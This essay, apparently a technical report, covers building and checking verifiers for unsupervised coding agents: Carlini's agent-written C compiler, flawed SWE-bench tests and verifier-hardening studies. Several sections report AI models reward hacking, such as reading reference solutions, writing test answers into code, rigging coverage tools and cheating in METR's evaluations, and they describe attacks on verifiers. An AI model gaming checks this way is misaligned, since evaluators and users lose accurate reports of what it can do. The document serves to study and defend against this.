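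The team also monitored how the agent reached each solution, to catch shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. With both the filter and the monitoring, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved without shortcuts rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures count the same runs, the total pass rate fell from 69% to 61%, so the agent would have seemed worse to anyone who looked only at that number.

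The team considers a perfect verifier unrealistic. Tests can only approximate what people want, and people often notice what they left out of a specification only when a program gets it wrong. Better models also find gaps in the verifier that earlier models missed, so the team argues that developers have to keep improving it along with the agent. Carlini asked for a nearly perfect verifier in unusually favourable conditions, since a C compiler has a written language standard, large existing test suites and GCC as a reference. Developers of ordinary business software have to write most of their verifier themselves.

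## Programs that passed the tests and were still wrong

Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Within hours of its release, a user reported that it could not compile "Hello world". According to *CCC vs GCC*, the example came from the project's README and failed on fresh installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler did not search the right folders for two standard header files. It had presumably found them on the machines where the agents tested it, so the tests did not catch the problem.

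Some later, more systematic checks exposed behaviour that the agents' tests had covered too thinly, and others exposed qualities that the tests had apparently never measured.

### Behaviour the tests covered too thinly

The most serious kind of compiler bug is a miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no error but produces a program that does the wrong thing. Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from Regehr's research group, look for such bugs by generating random C programs. YARPGen computes in advance what each program should print. Csmith can't do that, so its users compile each program in two ways, such as with two compilers, and compare the results. In a test posted on GitHub, the new compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

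After seeing these results, Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen himself. He shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex, running the model GPT-5.3-Codex, to fix the bug and add a test for it. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs found no miscompilations, and neither did a run of about 200,000 Csmith programs. With no failures in 200,000 programs, the true failure rate for programs of that kind is very likely below 1 in 67,000, down from about 1 in 20 for YARPGen and 1 in 7 for Csmith before the fixes.

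The core of one failing program was a division:

```
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

The correct answer is 1,119,164,001. The number in the first line fits into an unsigned 32-bit integer, which holds values up to about 4.3 billion, but not into a signed one, whose maximum is about 2.1 billion. One of the 11 fixes, probably the one for this program, corrected an optimisation that treated many unsigned numbers as if they always fitted the signed range. Judging by Codex's descriptions, ten of the 11 bugs concerned the sign or width of integers. Regehr compares most of them to the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the standard closely. He doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC.

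The compiler's test suites must have contained many divisions and unsigned numbers, but this bug appears only when a large unsigned value, a wider divisor and an optimisation that applies to both occur together. Hand-written tests cover only a small share of such combinations. Random generators cover far more, but their programs look unlike anything a person would write, so the 14% failure rate doesn't mean that the compiler got 14% of ordinary programs wrong.

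In a later essay, Regehr puts the number of miscompilation bugs at 34 and says they were all easy to find. He doesn't explain the higher figure. The two overnight runs found nothing after the eleventh fix, so he may be including bugs that other people found or counting differently. He also believes the compiler would not have had these bugs if the agents had used both generators while they worked.

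A C compiler also has to flag certain errors in the programs it receives. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a review by an experienced compiler writer, found that the new compiler misses many of them, such as arithmetic on a structure (a group of variables under one name) and several declarations of the same name in the same scope. The reviewer suspects the cause is the model's training data, since most published code compiles and so lacks these errors. The tests may also have contributed, because a suite of valid programs can't show whether a compiler accepts invalid ones. The C standard has 80 clauses that require such checks, and a free collection of tests for them already exists, so this gap would have been fairly easy to close.

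The outside attempt to build Linux, which ended in some 40,000 linker errors, probably belongs in the same group. Carlini's agents had built a kernel that started and ran, but he doesn't say which of the kernel's optional features that build included. A build with other features would have used parts of the compiler that his test didn't use.

### Qualities nobody measured

*CCC vs GCC* also compiled SQLite, a database program, with both compilers and ran the same 42 operations on each version. The results were identical, and both versions passed five further tests of unusual inputs. But GCC's version, compiled without optimisation, finished in 10.3 seconds, while the new compiler's version took two hours and six minutes, or 737 times as long.

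That figure depends almost entirely on one query, which selects the rows of one table whose values don't appear in another. The query took 7,432 seconds with the new compiler and 0.047 seconds with GCC. The other 41 operations together took roughly nine times as much processor time as with GCC, and some simple ones, such as inserting 100,000 rows, took less than twice as long.

*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to small delays that add up over about a billion loop iterations. This can't be the whole explanation, because by its own estimates each iteration takes at most 12 times as long, while the query takes 158,000 times as long. GCC's version also could not have completed a billion iterations in 0.047 seconds. The two versions probably reached the same answer by different routes, perhaps because the new compiler mistranslated the part of SQLite that decides how to run a query. If so,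 the slowness is caused by a correctness bug that comparing query results cannot reveal.

The compiler's optimisation settings have no effect because it runs the same 15 optimisation steps at every level. Some of those steps may not work at all. Shape of Code found that the compiler's source code includes a standard optimisation meant to compute a repeated expression only once, but in a few small tests the compiled programs still computed the expression every time. A test that checks only a program's output passes whether or not the optimisation works.

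Other neglected qualities include size and memory use. The compiled SQLite was about three times as large as GCC's version, and compiling it took six times as much memory. The compiled programs also lacked the information programmers need to trace a crash to a particular function.

Carlini reported the slow output himself, and he had assigned one agent to improve it. But he doesn't mention any test that measured speed, and a compiler test normally passes whether the program takes one second or nine, if both are within the time limit. Regehr argues that a model can't be trusted to do well on anything nobody measures. He expects the agents would have produced much faster code if their tests had reported its speed, though he calls this pure speculation.

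### Was the compiler fitted to its tests?

Given these faults, the agents might have written either a real compiler with gaps in it or something that worked only on their test suites. Regehr thought it quite possible that the compiler was "irrevocably specialized" to its tests, with a design that could not handle C in general.

Regehr's repairs suggest otherwise. He gave Codex only the shrunken programs and two reference compilers, GCC and LLVM, with no guidance on the design. He had half expected clumsy patches that would gradually make the code worse, but 11 fixes were enough. The Csmith result is especially strong evidence because Codex had worked only on failures that YARPGen found. If it had merely patched those cases, Csmith's programs would probably still have failed. Codex went badly wrong only once, on a program that had become invalid when Regehr shrank it, and he discarded that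 attempt.

Other reviewers came to similar conclusions. *Shape of Code* tried rarely used features of C, such as complex numbers and obscure rules about the scope of names, and the compiler handled them. Chris Lattner, who created Clang, called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" in a review for Modular, the company he runs.

This evidence has limits. The two generators use only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more bugs outside that part. He knows that the fixes work, but he didn't read them, so he doesn't know whether they are well written. The bugs he repaired were also the kind that a short failing program can demonstrate. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's other limitations but only partly succeeded.

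### Benchmark tests that reject correct solutions

Benchmarks for coding agents provide many more cases than a single compiler project, because each has hundreds of tasks with their own tests, and thousands of agent solutions are available to check. The two most studied are SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. Both take their tasks from the history of real software projects, and both have tests that accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones.

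Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per task, to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in February 2026, of 138 of the 500 remaining tasks, chosen because the company's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

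In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the task description didn't mention. One task asks for a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original developer wrote, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. The description of a task from sympy, a mathematics library, covers one bug, but the original change fixed three, and the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had other faults.

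The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard, and faulty tests are probably more common among those. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks, 362 of which this audit did not cover. If the faulty tasks were all impossible, an agent that solved every other task would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure improvement.

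But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the published release notes. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or task description from memory for at least some tasks. A pass on a faulty task may therefore show only that the model had seen the answer in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

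It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed.

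Most of the faults were again overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions. This time OpenAI also looked for tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two, which suggests that weak tests are harder to recognise than strict ones.

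The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound. At least 56 of the solved tasks must therefore have been broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these solutions may be correct and have happened to match what a strict test required, but others must have passed for worse reasons.

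### Wrong patches that pass

Finding wrong solutions among those that passed requires better tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks, for about $1.60 per task. The researchers ran these tests on both the agent's solution and the original developer's fix. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

One of the tasks comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values should handle missing data. In the official test, the same positions are missing from both lists, so the lists stay the same length when the gaps are dropped. One agent's solution dropped the missing values from each list separately and reported an error if the lengths then differed. It passed the test, but it fails whenever only one value of a pair is missing. An added test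 with gaps only in x exposed the mistake.

The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Agents had submitted 584 solutions that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of them, or 15.7%, failed the new tests. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, 170 of the 599 passing solutions to 23 such tasks failed the new tests.

They also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. It searched the log for lines ending in "ok" and took the text before that as the test's name. Some tests print a description on a second line, and the program recorded that description as the name, so it had the wrong list of tests for more than half of all tasks. With the tests unchanged, a corrected version of the program showed that 79 solutions in SWE-bench Verified and 64 in Lite had passed by mistake.

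Together, the two corrections exposed 345 wrong solutions that the two benchmarks had counted as passes. This changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard. The top agent dropped from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up. These effects are modest, but the method could examine only tasks that at least one agent had solved, and it relied on a model that is now old.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later used a more aggressive method and found much larger effects. A model first wrote tests for lines of code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong fixes that still passed the official tests, along with new tests that caught them. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

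The top 30 agents on the leaderboard had 11,041 solutions that passed the official tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. If the new tests are right, that agent got 189 of the 500 tasks wrong, and the official tests accepted 83 of those wrong solutions, or 44%. That false-pass rate is far above the 5% that was already a problem in the acceptance formula. It is probably so high because agents test their work before they submit it, so the remaining mistakes are the ones that ordinary tests miss.

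The new tests may not always be right. The study's main example is a change to how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. The official test only tries a password that is already text, and 25 solutions without the conversion passed it but failed a new test that uses a number. The study's summary of the request doesn't mention numbers as passwords, so by the standards of OpenAI's audit, the new test could count as demanding unstated behaviour. The researchers try to relax tests that depend too closely on the original fix, with three models voting on whether an alternative version is equivalent. Even so, some of the 2,184 rejected solutions may be acceptable.

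Developers wrote both the strict tests and the weak ones to check one change that they already had in front of them. They had no reason to keep the details of that change out of the tests, or to rule out wrong solutions that nobody had proposed. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro and found weak tests about as often as in SWE-bench Verified. A company that turns its own code history into tasks for agents would probably run into the same problems.

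### How a test can pass for the wrong reason

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces one false pass step by step. Programs often hold their output in memory before displaying it, and a command called flush sends it out immediately. In Django, calling flush on a certain output object had no effect. The official test for the fix writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether the underlying output stream was flushed at any point.

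Qwen3-Coder 30B changed the write command so that every write also flushes the stream, but it left the flush command broken. The test passed because the two writes flushed the stream, even though the flush call it was supposed to check still did nothing. The patch also passed every other official check that Gao ran, and the agent reported that it had fixed the bug. But the patch had introduced a new bug, because writing to output objects that can't be flushed now caused an error.

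After the first write, a better test would discard what it had recorded, call flush, and check the result immediately. The faulty patch fails such a test, while the official fix and a correct patch by another model pass it.

The official test was even weaker. Gao removed both the writes and the call to flush, and the test still passed with a correct fix in place, because Python automatically flushes the object when the program stops using it.

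This is one patch for one bug, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The model showed no sign of trying to deceive anyone. It made a plausible change, ran the test and saw it pass. Carlini warns that with agents working alone, "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done", and here the agent itself made that mistake.

### Reward hacking or a weak verifier

A false pass can come from an honest mistake like this one or from an agent that exploited the verifier. These need different repairs, since a missing test has to be written, while an agent that reaches off-limits material has to be blocked from it. Luo, Luu and colleagues tried to measure the two separately in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (September 2026). They work at Scale AI, the company that made SWE-bench Pro.

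They call a pass unearned if the agent got full marks without really solving the task. They count an unearned pass as a violation, their term for confirmed reward hacking, only if the record of the run shows that the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation or misrepresented its work, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected its grade or was meant to. Otherwise, they call the pass neutral. In one neutral case, the agent put its tests in a new file although the task required an existing one. In another, it claimed that a web page confirmed its answer, but the text it had retrieved contained no such confirmation.

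One language model judged each run from its record, and a second tried to overturn the verdict. If the two disagreed, a third model decided. This last step changed 7.9% of the verdicts. Every pass counted as legitimate unless a judge found evidence against it.

The researchers examined 3,810 passing runs from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. The models passed roughly 3,400 tasks, counting a task once for each model that passed it. Of these passes, 196 were violations and 117 were neutral, about 9% in total. SWE-bench Pro accounted for 138 of the 196 violations but only a seventh of the passed tasks. Most of its violations involved access to reference solutions that the benchmark should have kept out of reach.

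For comparisons between models, the researchers used tasks that the compared models had all passed, except that the newest models had passed slightly fewer. These smaller sets contain 170 violations and 91 neutral passes. On SWE-bench Pro, the results were as follows:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Neutral passes | Share unearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 0 | 24% |
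| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 0 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 0 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) | 29 (28%) | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 2 (2%) | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 (4%) | 4% |

Different models can get unearned passes for different reasons. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed the same 104 tasks, but almost all of the older model's unearned passes came from weak verifiers, while almost all of the newer model's came from reward hacking. A team that studied only the older model would have concluded that the tests needed more cases and might have overlooked the access problem.

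Raw scores can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra passed 96. Without the unearned passes, Astra has 92 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 31. These adjusted scores may exaggerate the gap in ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly.

The fall in violations among the newest models is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or to the code's history, so the newer models may have had fewer opportunities to commit violations. They don't claim that the newer models are better aligned. A model that gives up a shortcut may also fail the task, which then drops out of the comparison. These dropped tasks explain only a small part of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 had 24 violations on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

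The rates don't describe SWE-bench Pro as a whole either. GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 of its tasks, which would be very unlikely on a typical sample of the benchmark. The check on the judges was also small. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31 when choosing between legitimate, neutral and violation. The judges matched the researchers on all 31, but these were the easier cases, and one researcher was consistently harsher than the other.

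### One model with three scores

With so many violations, a model's overall result can depend on how the evaluator scores them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests new AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On its standard agent harness, it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested.

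| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable.

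Each rule has a bias. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The tasks take a person at most about a day, so the two higher figures are extrapolations well beyond anything METR tested.

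METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the agent harness can also affect how much a model cheats, so another evaluator might have measured a different rate with the same model.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. But scores on other benchmarks may have the same weakness, as the results on SWE-bench Pro suggest. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

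METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Luo and colleagues found no violations by GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro, but their judges could only count violations that appeared in the records.

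## Building a verifier and checking it

A team building its own verifier for an unsupervised agent first has to decide where the correct answers will come from. Then it has to test the verifier, because faults in it can go unnoticed for months.

### Where correct answers come from

An oracle is any source of correct answers for a test. The easiest kind to get is an existing test suite for a public standard. Regehr gives the example of JustHTML, a Python program that reads web pages and works out their structure. A coding agent built it against a large existing test suite, much as Carlini's agents built their compiler. The suite defined correct output but not good code organisation, and the agent produced a poor architecture. The program's author manually guided the agent through the restructuring, and later added speed tests and a fuzzer, which feeds a program random input to try to make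 it fail.

A reference program can give an answer for any input, including ones nobody anticipated. GCC was the reference in the search for faulty kernel files. Random program generators such as Csmith complement a reference by supplying the inputs. Regehr considers these generators much stronger oracles than a fixed test suite because each one represents a vast collection of tests.

A verifier can check some programs' answers without a complete reference. In their benchmark of restored and rebuilt software, Liu and colleagues checked that a statistics program's results matched, within a small tolerance, values certified by a US standards institute. For a program that designs circuits, a solver tried to prove that each circuit matched its description for every possible input. Accounting software had to satisfy invariants, rules that must always hold, such as that a ledger balances. The verifier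 checked these rules after every document, using amounts in whole cents, and counted a one-cent discrepancy as a failure.

Type checkers and static analysers look for mistakes without running the program. They check code that no test runs, but a program can pass them and still compute the wrong thing.

A verifier can give a stronger guarantee by checking proofs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models to write programs in languages such as Dafny, whose tools can prove properties of code. A person supplies a specification of what the program must guarantee. The model writes the program and the intermediate steps of the proof, and the checker either certifies that every execution meets the specification or lists what it could not prove. A model can get a certificate without proving the program correct, either by weakening the specification or by assuming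 a step instead of proving it. The model must therefore return the specification unchanged, and a separate audit looks for both tricks.

A proof also covers only what the specification states. If a sorting function's specification requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### Measures that pull against each other

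Because models neglect whatever nobody measures, Regehr proposes leaving them no way to do the job badly. He calls this goal "zero degrees of freedom" and admits that it is an aspiration. Each oracle removes some freedom, and two that constrain the model in opposite directions can remove much more than either does alone.

His example comes from compilers. To optimise a program, a compiler works out which bits of a number always have the same value. If the program multiplies an unknown whole number by four, for example, the last two bits of the result are always zero. A transfer function is the code that derives such facts for one operation. It is sound if every fact it derives is true, and more precise the more facts it derives.

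Soundness and precision are each easy to achieve alone. A function can be sound by claiming nothing, or precise by claiming to know every bit, though it will then usually be wrong. Only a function that does real analysis can score well on both. When Regehr gave Codex one tool that checked soundness and another that measured precision, it produced better functions than he had seen in any real compiler or in his own group's automated search, though he gives no figures for the comparison. He didn't restrict the functions' size and they grew rather large, but a limit is easy to add.

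The same idea applies to ordinary software, for example when a compiler's tests include both valid and invalid programs. Anthropic needed opposed tests when it taught Claude to search the web. Testing only questions that need a search would have favoured a model that searches for everything, so the team added questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

Opposed measures still allow some tricks. For example, a program with the test answers written into it can be both fast and correct on the tests. Regehr has seen models write in test answers, leave out inconvenient benchmarks, and rig the tool that measures how much of the code the tests run. He says people can discover some of these tricks only by watching the agent and inspecting its work.

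### Making an oracle usable

An agent can also waste a good oracle if the tool is awkward to use. Regehr's practical advice includes the following:

- The tool should be fast, run locally inside the agent's sandbox, and give the same result every time.
- Its output should be short and specific. A compiler warning should give the column as well as the line, and a proof tool should show a concrete case that fails.
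- The command's help text should be enough to use it. Any special settings belong in the project's instructions.
- The instructions should give one fixed sequence of steps, because offering several options usually doesn't work.
- They should separate hard requirements, such as passing tests, from soft ones, such as speed, and explain what to do when two oracles disagree.
- Every tool should be where the instructions say it is. An agent that can't find a tool may write its own version or use an unsuitable substitute.

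He suggests working on features and correctness first and adding speed measurements later. Code coverage tools, which measure how much of the code the tests run, can expose unnecessary code, but he warns against making coverage a goal for the agent.

He knows of no good oracle for architecture, maintainability, duplicated code or needless complexity. An agent once added an elaborate system for coordinating parallel work to a program that does only one thing at a time, and no tool would have flagged it. A person also needs to judge the polish of a user interface. Fuzzers find many security holes but may miss others, such as the misuse of an encryption library. In March 2026 he concluded that code from coding agents was generally unsuitable for uses where these qualities matter.

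### Four checks on a verifier

Before trusting a verifier, a team can test it on four kinds of solution. It must accept a reference solution and other correct solutions, and reject an empty solution and deliberately damaged ones.

Take a small task. The agent has to write a function called `unique` that returns a list with each number from a given list once. The order doesn't matter, and the function must not change the list it receives. A hurried programmer might write this verifier:

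```
def verify(unique):
    return unique([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]
```

It rejects an empty solution and accepts the obvious correct one, so it passes the two easiest checks. The other two expose three mistakes. The function rejects a correct solution that returns the numbers in sorted order. It also accepts one that removes only the first repeated number, and one that returns the right result but empties the original list. A better version uses more lists, ignores order and checks for changes to the input:

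```
def verify(unique):
    for numbers in ([], [5], [3, 1, 3, 2], [2, 2, 2, 1, 1]):
        given = list(numbers)
        result = unique(given)
        if not isinstance(result, list) or given != numbers:
            return False
        if sorted(result) != sorted(set(numbers)):
            return False
    return True
```

| Solution | Should pass | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
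| Returns nothing | no | rejects | rejects |
| Keeps the first copy of each number | yes | accepts | accepts |
| Returns the distinct numbers in sorted order | yes | rejects | accepts |
| Returns the list unchanged | no | rejects | rejects |
| Removes only the first repeated number | no | accepts | rejects |
| Returns the right list but empties the original | no | accepts | rejects |

The second verifier computes the correct answer itself, so it can also test random lists, which a function with four memorised answers would fail. A real verifier also has to count a crash in the agent's code as a failure.

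Testing with deliberately damaged programs is called mutation testing. The team can also damage the verifier to test its collection of saved solutions. If the team deletes the condition `given != numbers` from the second verifier, only the last solution in the table gets a different verdict. Without that solution, nobody would notice if the condition were missing. Each condition in the verifier should therefore have at least one saved solution whose verdict depends on it.

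In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six such checks on 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks. They compared each verdict with the label they had given the solution, and repeated every run to see whether the verdict changed. They recorded which version of the verifier produced each verdict, and looked for solutions that the verifier could not tell apart but that had opposite labels. They also confirmed that their solutions would expose a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference. Finally, they altered one condition in the verifier to see whether any verdict changed.

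They removed 45 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, because of confirmed faults in the original verifiers. In 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Mutation testing can also show what kind of mistake a verifier misses. Abrich edited correct runs on AppWorld and WorkArena, two benchmarks in which agents operate office and consumer software. Neither benchmark's verifier accepted any edited run that he could confirm had left work undone or saved a wrong value. But both accepted some runs that did the task and also made a change nobody had asked for. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers, and the verifier accepted a run that sent one request twice. The WorkArena verifier accepted all 36 usable runs that filled in an extra form field when it ran once, after the form was submitted.

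Adding a check on the number of new records fixed the AppWorld gap. The new check rejected all six duplicates, accepted the six correct runs, and still accepted 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests. Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, so the results don't show how often agents make such changes. They suggest that a verifier for a coding agent should check which files and records changed, as well as whether the requested feature works.

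### Thresholds, references and other hidden faults

Most of the 28 verifier defects in the software-revival benchmark caused correct work to be rejected. Liu and colleagues found several of them with methods any team could copy.

One way to check a verifier is to solve each task exactly as instructed and see whether the result meets the required accuracy. In one case, the first such check showed that four tolerances could not be met. Running the reference program through the verifier had not exposed the problem, because that only compared the program's output with itself.

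Another way to check a verifier is to compare the answers of separate agents. In one case, three models gave exactly the same currency amounts, all different from the reference, which turned out to use a scale factor that the specification never mentioned. Agreement can also mislead, as when four solutions gave the same area for a shape but the reference, which differed, was right. The program that generated the reference had repaired the shape before measuring it, while the verifier measured the unrepaired one.

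A third defect survived because the expected answers came from the reference program itself. The program's timing for a signal change did not match an example in the specification, and the researchers noticed only when three models' results all came one step earlier than the program's. The researchers now work out some expected answers by hand and keep them with the task.

Both defects that let wrong work pass were in the scoring. Three criteria required a program to pass at least 90% of the cases. With 13 circuit designs, the threshold was 11.7, so 12 correct designs earned full marks even though the solver had proved the thirteenth wrong. A percentage threshold is reasonable for approximate numerical results, but a proven error should always count as a failure.

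The other one affected a fluid simulation task. The verifier relied on an accuracy figure that the agent's program reported for itself, so a 134-line program that performed no simulation could get full marks. The strongest models had written real simulations, but the task had never required them to, and Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim based on those scores. The verifier should have recomputed the figure from the program's output.

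Anthropic's guide to evaluations describes a larger distortion on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Among other faults, the verifier rejected 96.12 when it expected 96.124991…, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%. The guide recommends that two experts independently reach the same verdict on a solution. It also treats a task as probably faulty if a leading model never solves it in many attempts.

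### Measuring the error rate

These checks find particular faults, but measuring how often a verifier is wrong requires a larger collection of realistic solutions. *Gaia2*, a benchmark of tasks in a simulated smartphone, measured this in two steps. It first altered correct runs in ways that should or should not change the verdict, which was quick but could only catch anticipated mistakes. It then compared the verifier's verdicts with hand labels for 450 real agent runs.

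The verifier compares each change an agent makes with a reference. It requires an exact match for details such as an email's recipient and uses a language model only for flexible parts such as the wording. For comparison, the same model received all the criteria and the full list of actions and judged the whole run.

| | Agreement with human labels | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs that it accepted |
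|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules plus a model for free text | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, the model alone accepted about a third of the wrong runs, and the combined verifier accepted about one in 200. The second rate is based on only one or two runs, so it is very uncertain.

It takes many examples to show that a verifier has a low error rate. If a verifier rejects all n wrong solutions it is tested on, its true false-pass rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A task on which only 1% of attempts are correct needs a false-pass rate of about 0.05%, and showing that takes some 6,000 different wrong solutions. If half of the attempts are correct, the false-pass rate can be as high as 5.3%, and about 57 wrong solutions are enough. This is a good reason to split a hard task into easier parts with their own tests, although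 the errors in the parts then add up. The wrong solutions also have to resemble what the agent submits, because almost any verifier can reject crude mistakes.

### Keeping the tests out of reach

An accurate verifier can still give false passes if the agent can change the verifier's files or recorded results. The usual protection is to run the final tests in a new container that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce, and to have the server that runs the tests record the result. For a compiler project, that means copying only the compiler's source code. The agent can keep copies of the ordinary tests in its workspace, but changing them doesn't affect the final verdict.

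Each run should also start from a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the code history left by earlier attempts.

The team should also keep some tests hidden, because they can show whether a program works only on the cases the agent has seen. Liu and colleagues gave agents a specification and three worked examples for each program they had to rebuild, and hid the verifier, its data and its thresholds. If a program passes 99% of the visible tests and 90% of 500 hidden ones, the margin of error on the 90% is less than three points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The hidden tests may be harder, though, unless the team split a single collection at random into visible and hidden tests.

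Hidden tests must not enforce requirements missing from the task description, such as the function name in the pylint task. They also stop being useful once the agent receives their error messages and starts working on them, so a team that passes on those messages needs new hidden tests. A random generator can keep producing new ones indefinitely, and the overnight Csmith run on Carlini's compiler was in effect a hidden test of this kind.

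### Repairing a verifier without breaking it

When an agent passes a task without doing it, the team has to fix the verifier without making it reject honest work. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. In a preliminary audit, they asked three leading models to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing them. The models found at least one way in 409 tasks, or 22%, although they couldn't see the verifiers' code.

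The repair process first moves each verifier into a separate sandbox. A model then tries to pass without solving the task, this time with access to the verifier's code, and the same model, in a separate role, fixes the flaw that let it pass. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version. The system keeps a repair only if a reviewer confirms that it doesn't weaken the tests or change the task, every saved correct solution still passes, and a new agent that has seen only the task can solve it.

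The models that made the repairs were weaker than those used to test the result. The table shows success rates per attempt on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 155 from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna made the repairs. The attack columns show the rates for agents that the researchers had told to cheat.

| Benchmark and model | Normal attempts that passed | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with the verifier's code visible |
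|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |
| SETA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% → 90.3% | 69.0% → 20.2% | 80.6% → 66.2% |
| SETA, Claude Opus 5 | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |
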